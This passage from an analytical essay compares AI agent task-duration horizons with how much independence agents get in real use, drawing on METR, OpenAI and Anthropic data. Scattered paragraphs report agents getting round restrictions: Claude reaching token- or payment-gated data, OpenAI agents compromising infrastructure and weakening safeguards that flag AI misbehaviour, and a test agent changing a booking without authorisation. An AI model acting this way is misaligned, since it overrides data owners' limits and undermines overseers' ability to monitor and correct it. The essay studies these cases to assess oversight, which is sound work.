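| Chance of getting each unit right | Gap if the supervisor wants 50% | Gap if the supervisor wants 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 units | 1 unit |
| 99% | 68 units | 5 units |

The more capable agent can go about five times as long between checks. In this sense, capability is a precondition of justified independence, because no change in permissions would make the 95% agent safe to leave for 68 units at either standard. But the 99% agent can work alone for anywhere from 5 to 68 units, depending on how much certainty the supervisor wants, and that depends on how much harm a mistake would do in that job. Li and colleagues also call for a check before any action that cannot be undone, however long the usual gap.

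Employers give people independence in a similar way, assigning longer jobs once shorter ones have gone well, so it is reasonable to ask why agents should face a stricter standard. One difference is that an employee's record usually includes the times they came back with a question, admitted a mistake or declined to do something. A horizon records only completed tasks, although an employer could collect the rest by watching how the agent behaves on real jobs.

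### When the agent should have stopped

These omissions would matter less if the untested abilities reliably improved with the tested ones. Some may, but the willingness to stop can conflict with the ability to complete tasks. Half of the o1 failures that Kwa and colleagues read came from giving up too early, so an agent that gives up less often should have a longer horizon. A blocked path in METR's tests is usually part of the problem to solve, but at the charity it might be a password that somebody set to keep the agent out.

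Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude did not respect that difference. In some, Claude reached data that should have required an access token or a payment. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

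The report is a set of examples, so it does not show that agents with longer horizons ignore restrictions more often. A more capable agent might be better at recognising which obstacles are deliberate. But the cases do show that an agent can be good at getting past obstacles without knowing when to leave them alone. Claude's behaviour also resembles level 5 as Feng and colleagues describe it, where the agent keeps trying until it resolves the obstacle or finds a way round it. That persistence can be good work or misconduct, depending on why the obstacle is there.

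### A necessary condition

The argument from long tasks to independence therefore shows only that people should not leave a long, varied, unchecked job to an agent that seldom completes jobs of that length and kind. Within the domain tested, a long horizon is good evidence that an agent completes such jobs often enough, provided the horizon is measured at a success rate as high as the job requires. The argument does not apply to the backup program, because its work never varies. An agent that usually fails may also be worth running overnight if checking its results takes almost no effort.

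This makes a short horizon more informative than a long one. An agent with a four-minute horizon is clearly unfit to move eleven years of donor records unsupervised. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would probably complete the same eight-hour job, and that may be good enough if the manager checks a sample of the new records against the old spreadsheets. Before going home, the manager would still want to know how the agent would handle the two Hassans, and whether it would try to get into the payroll files if the donor records referred to them.

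## How much independence are agents given in real use?

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them without someone stepping in to help. Around the same time, leading models had a 50% horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. Records of use can show how much help agents need and how much freedom people give them, which METR's tests do not measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. But in records of use, users choose the tasks and language models usually score the results.

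### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI published two studies of how its own research staff use coding agents, on September 6 and November 18, 2026. For the first, OpenAI had an AI agent classify past sessions. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

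The second study used an updated method. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded without anyone intervening:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use of Claude, success rates also fall as tasks get longer, so the general pattern in METR's tests appears in real work.

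The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures along with OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could raise the overall success rate even if agents got no better at any kind of task. If researchers delegated only these two kinds, and monitoring grew from a tenth of the total to half, the rate would rise from 30% to 52%, nearly as large a gain as the real one.

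The September study also found that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks in the 4–8 hour group.

If more than half of the successes involved help, the total success rate must be more than double the unassisted rate. For the November figures, that would mean a total success rate on 4–8 hour tasks above 26% in March and, if people were still helping as often, above 70% in October. These estimates are rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two studies. Still, an agent that finishes a third of its day-long tasks alone, and most of them when people help, is useful but needs supervision.

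OpenAI claims to have built a "research intern", which it defined as a system able to carry out, under human direction, some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending the October trend on a METR-style curve gives an unassisted success rate of about 17% for a task of three working days. That rate is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since a human intern who needed correcting partway through most long assignments would still be an intern. But it does mean that "a few days" is not the time an intern-level agent can go without help.

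OpenAI researchers run agents for many hours a day despite these failures. According to The Rundown AI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, or about 46 hours, which is equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock. A researcher who watched one agent for a full eight-hour workday would see about a sixth of that time.

Use varies widely between people. In October, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices, while those of a researcher at the 90th percentile cost $23,000. Fortune (2026) wrote that a few users in the September study seemed comfortable with many agents, while most used them more sparingly and hesitantly.

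Researchers keep some kinds of work for themselves. High-level planning made up very little of the text agents produced between January and August, although the use of agents grew in every category of research. In interviews for the November study, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months.

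### How Claude's users supervise it

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, covers a much wider group of users. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from beginning to end, but most of that work was programming. Software that other companies had built on Claude gave them a broader sample, but they could examine only individual actions there, such as running a program or sending a message. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and the researchers could not inspect it directly.

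Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. One might expect experienced users to interrupt less as well, but they interrupted more, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

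Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A beginner who approves each command has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. Experienced users would therefore appear to give the agent more independence than beginners do if a scale counted approvals, but less if it counted interruptions.

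Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

Claude Code also limits its own independence. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. This is some evidence that an agent can recognise when it needs help, an ability METR's tests don't measure. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

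Claude Code's typical uninterrupted turn still lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly across model releases, then fell somewhat after mid-January. When Anthropic's staff used Claude Code, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

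Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The smooth rise is decent evidence that something besides ability limited run lengths, since ability presumably improves in steps when a new model comes out. The short typical run is weaker evidence, because someone who asks for a small change and gets it in 45 seconds hasn't withheld any independence from the agent. The staff figures are also hard to interpret, since people may have intervened less just because the agent was making fewer mistakes.

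### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a more direct measure of how independently AI works in the company's own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is meant to show the public how much of AI development is done by AI. The measure uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

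A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own research and development. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. The final index weights tasks by human working time.

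By this measure, Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and Claude did none of it with full autonomy. In one example that The Rundown AI relays, Claude did nearly all the work. It diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy it.

Horizons grew much more slowly over the same six months. Doubling every 3.6 months would make them about three times longer, while the share of work that Claude led grew at least 26-fold. Because the index depends on a cutoff, a modest improvement can move many tasks from collaboration to leadership. The same could happen if staff started writing one broad prompt instead of ten narrow ones. Claude also rates the work it does, so any tendency to overstate its own role would inflate the index.

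The 26% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. OpenAI counts how often agents succeed at tasks that people chose to delegate, while Anthropic estimates what share of all its research work Claude leads. A company whose staff delegate only easy tasks could have a high success rate even though agents lead little of its work.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, reaches a more restrained conclusion about the company's own AI research. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration. Some components are becoming automated, but humans remain involved.

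### Are real horizons 33 times shorter?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons are badly misleading about real work. Naam compares the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside each company with the 80% horizon that benchmarks predict for the same models. The benchmark figure is 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks leaving out much of the messiness of real jobs, because they need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

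Naam reports an even larger gap for the best model available on September 1, 2026. The model's predicted 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. At those horizons, a manager who wanted an 80% chance of success could delegate very little.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Suppose the tasks in each group sit at its geometric middle, 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer. METR's curve can then be drawn through the two points for each month, giving these horizons:

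| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes and barely grew, which fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has lengthened far more slowly than forecasts predicted. But both 80% figures come from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data. If agents had done slightly worse in October, succeeding at 32% of the 4–8 hour tasks instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would rise to 28 minutes.

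The 50% horizon is much more robust, because agents succeeded at close to half of the 2–4 hour tasks. The same change to the October figure would move it by only a few minutes. METR's November estimate, a working week, is about 18 times as long, so the gap is large even without relying on 80% horizons. The 50% horizon still doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. Some of that growth may come from changes in what researchers delegated.

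**Reconstructed benchmarks.** The 80% horizons on the benchmark side of Naam's comparison are estimates of what METR would find, converted from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If all of Naam's ratios use the same internal figures, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps imply benchmark horizons of a little over six hours, which is plausible for models with a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. The 26.7-hour horizon behind the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps is implausible because it would be two-thirds of the 50% horizon, and METR has usually found 80% horizons to be at most a quarter as long as 50% ones. Those two gaps are therefore probably much too large.

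**Impossible tasks.** Some real requests can't be completed by anyone, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. METR tries to remove such tasks, but a company's records include them. Like faulty tasks in a test suite, they distort horizons most at high success rates. Removing a given share of impossible tasks from OpenAI's October figures changes the horizons as follows:

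| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to about 12-fold if 20% of tasks were impossible, and to about 7-fold if 30% were. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share. It can't be much above 20% for monitoring training runs, since agents succeeded at 79% of those tasks, but it could be higher for other work. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

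A related problem is that people sometimes intervene when the agent doesn't need help. When Anthropic studied why people interrupt Claude Code, 7% of interruptions came from users who had received enough help to continue alone, another 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. If OpenAI's researchers behave similarly, some runs not counted as unassisted successes would have succeeded without intervention.

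Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and this could make the true gap larger or smaller than Naam's. If they keep the hardest work for themselves, the agents' success rate is higher than it would be on all research tasks, and the true gap is larger. But they might also do the quick, familiar jobs themselves and give agents the unpleasant ones, such as tracking down a fault nobody understands, which would make the true gap smaller. As agents improve, people are likely to try them on harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

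OpenAI's human times are a classifier's estimates of how long "a human" would need, and it is unclear how well that human is supposed to know the company's code. METR times outsiders, and on METR's own code, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced employee, a task listed at three hours might take one of METR's contractors several days. A ratio of 18 would account for the whole 18-fold gap in 50% horizons, while a ratio of 5 would leave a gap of less than fourfold. These ratios come from one small experiment and may not apply to OpenAI, but differing familiarity with the code seems to be the most likely source of a large error in the comparison.

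Critics also suggested to Naam that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released the same kind of detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't settle whether Anthropic is far ahead, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

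Naam is right that the horizons on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of work that people can leave to an agent unsupervised, and METR says much the same about its own figures. The size of the gap is very uncertain. A good part of it may come from comparing outsiders' hours with insiders' hours, and solvable tasks with unsolvable ones. The rest would reflect a real difference between tidy tests and messy work. Naam's data don't show that METR's chart is wrong about the tasks METR uses.

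### Why people may give agents less independence than they could handle

Even a reliable agent needs time to show that it can work unchecked. Suppose the charity's manager will stop checking a certain kind of job only when there is good evidence that the agent fails less than 5% of the time. That takes about 59 successes in a row, because an agent that failed exactly 5% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of such a run (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). A programmer who gives an agent a dozen similar jobs a day could see that many successes in a week. With ten such jobs a month, the manager would need six months, and by then would probably be using a newer model with no record.

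One reason to expect agents' independence to spread unevenly is that work is harder to check in some fields than in others. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's wider sample, and programmers can run code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. People could therefore supervise agents more closely in those three fields for years, even if the agents were just as good there as in software engineering.

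Greater ability can lead people to reduce an agent's independence. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. The company therefore required staff to run Astra only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the amount for other models rose.

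### Why agents may get more independence than their abilities justify

It can be worth letting an agent work unsupervised even if it fails more than half the time, as long as its failures do little harm. OpenAI's researchers give agents thousands of attempts at tasks of several hours, knowing that many will fail, because they can discard a bad experiment or a broken piece of code. This gives the agents more independence than their reliability alone would justify, but it isn't reckless.

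Long tasks are more worrying because they are harder for agents to do and for people to supervise. In Anthropic's wider sample, a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures may be lower, since Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. If the first explanation is right, the time that close supervision takes leads people to supervise agents least on the tasks where agents fail most.

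At a large company, most supervision also has to be automatic. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions, and a monitoring system blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, but only around 50 of those reached a human reviewer, according to IT之家. The independence of these agents depends much more on how well the monitors work than on how long a task the agents can complete.

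Agents can also take independence that nobody meant to give them. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It brought the service back with significant new restrictions and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The agents in these cases were capable enough to get round their limits, so a longer task-duration horizon would not have been a reason to loosen those limits.

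Most agents have limited opportunity to do harm. Anthropic found that 80% of the actions in its wider sample came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of almost a million.

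## How could a level scheme use horizons without overclaiming?

A level scheme avoids overclaiming if its level names describe only what somebody has measured. A level whose name implies independence needs evidence besides a horizon. Researchers and engineers have proposed several kinds, including the share of decisions an agent makes, how much help it needs, how easily people can check and undo its work, and what happens to output when the people leave.

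### Horizon and autonomy on separate axes

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, by researchers at Salesforce, places agents on two axes. Autonomy is the share of decisions an agent makes without a person. Horizon is the length of the run needed to reach the goal, counted in actions, tokens or clock time, which differs from METR's horizon. The charity's nightly backup program has high autonomy and a short horizon, while an agent that needs approval for every step of a long job has low autonomy and a long horizon. A single scale would have to rank one of these systems above the other.

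The horizon axis has natural markers, such as the points at which a run outlasts the model's context window, the computer process it started in, the time between human check-ins, or the usual time before some component fails. Engineers can identify all of these from logs. But an inefficient agent takes longer to do the same task, so a scheme meant to grade ability would do better to use the time a human would need for the task.

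Autonomy is harder to measure because someone must decide what counts as a decision. In the Salesforce researchers' ten-day project, the agent woke 211 times to review progress and choose what to do, and it referred 25 matters to a person. The agent made about 89% of the decisions if each waking counts as one, and 96% if each of its 438 worker sessions counts too. Neither figure accounts for the importance of each decision, and those reserved for the person may have mattered more than most of the rest. The researchers call the project "an existence proof rather than a benchmark".

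A survey of agent software, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), gives a practical reason for rating task duration and autonomy separately. Longer tasks mostly strain an agent's memory and control software, so a company whose agents lose track of long jobs needs to improve the notes they keep. More autonomy mostly strains verification, logging and recovery, so better checks are needed before a company can supervise less.

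*Separating Capability from Permission* describes two systems at ExxonMobil whose capability and permission ratings differ. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal, but the company lets it act only under supervision because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can complete defined tasks but only gives advice, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source and equipment of the wrong size cannot be changed once it is down a well.

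ExxonMobil defines its capability levels with descriptions such as "junior operator" and "senior operator", and a measured horizon would make them more exact. The framework's designers avoid benchmarks because levels defined by them soon go out of date. That worry is fair, since METR has needed three task suites in under two years. One solution is to record a dated horizon as evidence for a level without including the number of hours in the level's definition.

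### How little help does an agent need?

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that it behaves at one of their five user-role levels and no higher. The certifier would run private tests, then state the maximum level for that model with its specific prompts, tools and environment. If the charity gave its agent a new tool for sending email, the developer would have to renew the certificate. Such a certificate limits how independently an agent works, but an agent that consults its user as promised may still do poor work.

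Feng and colleagues find an agent's level by adding help round by round, and they acknowledge that this test could be costly if it takes all five rounds. At METR's scale of about a thousand runs per model, five rounds would require about five thousand runs, about four thousand of them with a user available. Feng and colleagues' cheaper version starts at the level the testers expect, then reduces the help if the agent passes and increases it if the agent fails.

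The shortcut assumes that more help never makes results worse. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HAS-Bench* by running five models on the same tasks at different levels of human participation. In one task, a customer wanted to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights. Working alone, the agent kept the business-class cabin and changed the booking without authorisation. As an equal partner, it asked the customer about the cabin and got the booking right. Putting the customer in charge also worked, but took 50% more turns. Across the benchmark, equal partnership succeeded on up to 65.4% of the tasks that agents had failed alone, but giving the human still more authority sometimes lowered the results.

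Suppose an agent needs an 80% success rate to pass. It scores 70% alone, 85% when a user approves its actions, 78% when the user also gives advice, and 82% in close collaboration. Testers who start with no help will place it at level 4, where the user is an approver, but those who start at level 3 will see it fail, add more help, and place it at level 2. Publishing the success rate at every level would avoid this problem but would require all five rounds of testing.

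Simulated users are cheaper than real ones. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 programming tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. A language model plays the original user, and after each of the agent's turns it either stays silent or gives a question, correction or new requirement. The researchers score the final code and count the corrections separately. Stronger agents generally produced better code with fewer corrections.

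This is close to what a manager wants to know, but fewer than 1% of the sessions became tasks. The selection excluded work that depended mainly on private passwords, live services or deployment, where a manager would have most reason to hesitate before leaving an agent alone.

Minutes of human attention would also be a better measure of the trouble an agent causes than the number of corrections or questions. The charity's manager can say which folder to use in ten seconds, but might have to make a phone call to find out whether the two Hassans are one donor. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compares agents at equal numbers of interruptions and again at equal burden on the user, as judged by people.

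### Can people check and undo the work?

*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), a guide for software engineers, sets an agent's independence separately for each job. It recommends asking how quickly people will know that the agent is wrong, how cleanly they can undo what it did, and what would prove it right. A job doesn't qualify for high autonomy if errors surface slowly and are hard to reverse, and the only proof is the agent's own summary.

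An agent may deserve much more independence when rewriting a payment system than when writing documentation, even though the rewrite sounds riskier. This can happen if the rewrite has strong tests and a clean way to restore the old version, while nobody has an authoritative text to check the documentation against. The guide also warns against treating a high autonomy level as a status symbol, which a name like "week-long autonomous worker" encourages.

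A company could measure much of this by planting errors, timing how long people take to notice them, and rehearsing the recovery. The guide suggests tracking the average time between interventions, the review time per accepted change, and the share of defects that escape review. These figures describe the job and its safeguards as much as the agent. On an isolated copy of the donor database, an agent that failed nine times in ten could safely work alone all week while achieving almost nothing. A horizon adds an estimate of how likely the work is to succeed.

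### What happens when the humans leave?

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines three milestones by what would happen to a sector's output if everyone who works in it were removed. AI reaches adequacy when output would no longer fall to zero without the humans. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the humans, and supremacy when removing the humans would increase output. Chess has passed the supremacy milestone, but farming is still short of adequacy because tractors would sit idle with nobody to operate them.

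These milestones cover what METR's tests leave out, since nobody remains to write the instructions, repair the testing software or check the result. But they are hard to observe. Cotra points out that no company would hand its research to AI that could barely keep going, so adequacy could arrive unnoticed. In April 2026, Cotra thought that agents left to do AI research alone would probably get stuck within weeks, but would not have been totally shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy.

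In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use a milestone close to parity, roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI. In November 2026 they all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027. A company would still need a way to tell whether it had reached the milestone.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes a smaller test that gives the same research tasks to AI alone, people alone and mixed teams. Skilled participants are expensive, and the results depend on how good they are and which tasks the organisers choose. A short experiment could also miss slow failures, because AI might do well for a month by following plans that people made before they left.

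Indirect estimates cover only half of the comparison. After METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI had multiplied the researchers' effective labour by about ten. Computing power also drives progress, so doubling overall progress requires finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding them, labour must be multiplied by the square of that factor, which is four to nine. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

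On the same assumptions, removing the AI would slow algorithmic progress to 1/√10 of its current pace, a loss of about 68%. Anthropic would therefore be at parity if removing its human researchers slowed it by less than 68%. The tenfold estimate does not show whether the slowdown would be that small.

### One model under two schemes

Suppose the charity is considering a hypothetical agent called Heron. Its 50% horizon on software tasks is 30 hours, with a 95% interval of 14 to 65 hours, and its success rate falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's does (β = 0.6). The 30-hour estimate puts Heron in the day-to-week tier of Meta's task tiers. A manager who treated that tier as permission to delegate would give Heron any job of up to 40 hours.

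A two-axis scheme would first estimate Heron's chance of success at the relevant kind of work. The manager would then set Heron's permissions according to how easily people could check and undo the job.

| Job | Human time | Chance of success | Duration scale | Two-axis scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare and send tax receipts | 2 hours | 84% | Delegate | Heron prepares them, and a person approves them before they go out |
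| Move the volunteer rota to a new system | 16 hours | 59% | Delegate | Heron works overnight, and a person compares the two rotas before switching off the old system |
| Write a program to find duplicate donors, using a copy of the database | 60 hours | 40% | Do not delegate | Heron works alone within a spending limit, and a hidden test scores the result |
| Write a grant application | 10 hours | Unknown | Delegate | Heron produces drafts only, until someone has tested it on writing |

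The duration scale allows the agent too much autonomy with the receipts and too little with the duplicates. Wrong receipts are hard to correct once donors have them, while a failed program on a copy of the database costs only the computing bill.

The horizon mainly helps the manager decide whether a job is worth giving to Heron. How closely to supervise the job depends on how easily the work can be checked and undone. Even with a horizon of 300 hours, Heron would prepare the receipts correctly about 95% of the time, short of the 98% needed to send them unchecked. With a horizon of only three hours, Heron would succeed with the duplicates about one time in seven, but it would be just as safe to leave it working on them.

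The two-axis scheme takes more work because someone must assess each kind of job, and two managers might disagree about whether an hour spent comparing rotas is enough.

### What would a checkable claim state?

"Heron is a day-to-week agent" is not a claim that an outsider could test. To make it one, the developer would have to publish something like this:

| What to state | Heron's entry | What a reader can do with it |
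|---|---|---|
| Suite and domain | 180 software tasks, August 2026 version | Avoid applying the result to grant applications |
| Success rate | 30 hours at 50%, 3 hours at 80% | See how far the horizon falls when reliability matters |
| Interval | 14 to 65 hours at 50% | See that Heron may belong in the tier above |
| Source of human times | Outside professionals for 110 tasks, estimates for 70, including all those over 16 hours | Discount a horizon that depends on guesses |
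| Agent setup | Exact model version, tools, instructions, and limits on time and tokens | Run the same agent |
| Repeated runs | Six per task, with results for each task | Separate unreliable agents from ones that always fail the same tasks |
| Interventions allowed | None during a run; staff restarted 11 runs after software faults | Tell unassisted work from assisted work |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a precedent for such a list. It is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people misuse chemistry and biology. Developers who follow it report the model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and how the testers recruited the people used for comparison. They also report what result would have disproved the conclusion, and whether they registered that condition beforehand. Heron's developer could commit in advance to a lower tier if the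 bottom of the interval fell below eight hours. The bottom is 14 hours, so Heron would keep its tier.

A level scheme should list an agent's setup separately because people use the model together with the software around it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* defines an agent's level as the most complex task it can handle at a chosen success rate, and reports levels separately by domain, model and surrounding software. ExxonMobil's sensor-data system likewise rates higher as a whole than any of the agents inside it.

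The number of runs can make a test look larger than it is. Nguyen and Fithian give repeated runs of one task less weight because the results are so similar. If the correlation between runs of the same task were 0.7, six runs per task would provide about as much information on the average success rate as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.7) = 1.3 independent runs. A thousand runs on 180 tasks are therefore much weaker evidence than one run on each of a thousand tasks.

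The entry on interventions should include help given before, during and after the run. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies keep lists of which actions AI may take without human approval and which need approval or review. Attaching such a list to a level claim would show what "autonomous" meant in that test or deployment.

A developer could fill in every row honestly and still have a poor measure. Nguyen and Fithian suggest asking whether the tasks represent real work, whether a single ability score describes each AI well enough, and whether human time means the same thing for every task. They also suggest asking whether human time predicts success and whether equal steps on the scale represent equal gains, and they recommend publishing plots that address these two questions. One plot would show each AI's chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, such as one, four and 16 hours.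 For many decisions, that plot would be more useful than the horizon.

### Are profiles too complicated?

The obvious objection is that legislators and the public will not read a seven-row table. *Separating Capability from Permission* warns that people will apply a framework inconsistently or ignore it if it is too complex. For that reason, it uses only five levels, with short names such as "eyes on" and "mind off".

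This is a good argument for keeping labels short, but a weak argument for using only one. ExxonMobil's framework is designed for busy reviewers, including lawyers and risk managers, yet it gives each system two ratings. From the capability rating alone, a reviewer would learn that the sensor-data system can complete open-ended work, but not that an unsupervised repair might corrupt other data.

A scale can also be simple because its definitions are too sweeping. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale whose top level is an AI system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. That definition is easy to remember, but no finite test could show that a system meets it.

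Laws need clear thresholds, and a law can take its threshold from one row of the table. For example, a security rule might apply to any model whose interval for software tasks extends above 40 hours, which would include Heron. The full table can stay in a technical report for the people who check such claims.

The public label could then be two sentences: "Heron completes about half of 30-hour software tasks. A person must approve anything it sends to donors." If the label said only "day-to-week agent", a manager might let Heron send the receipts without approval.
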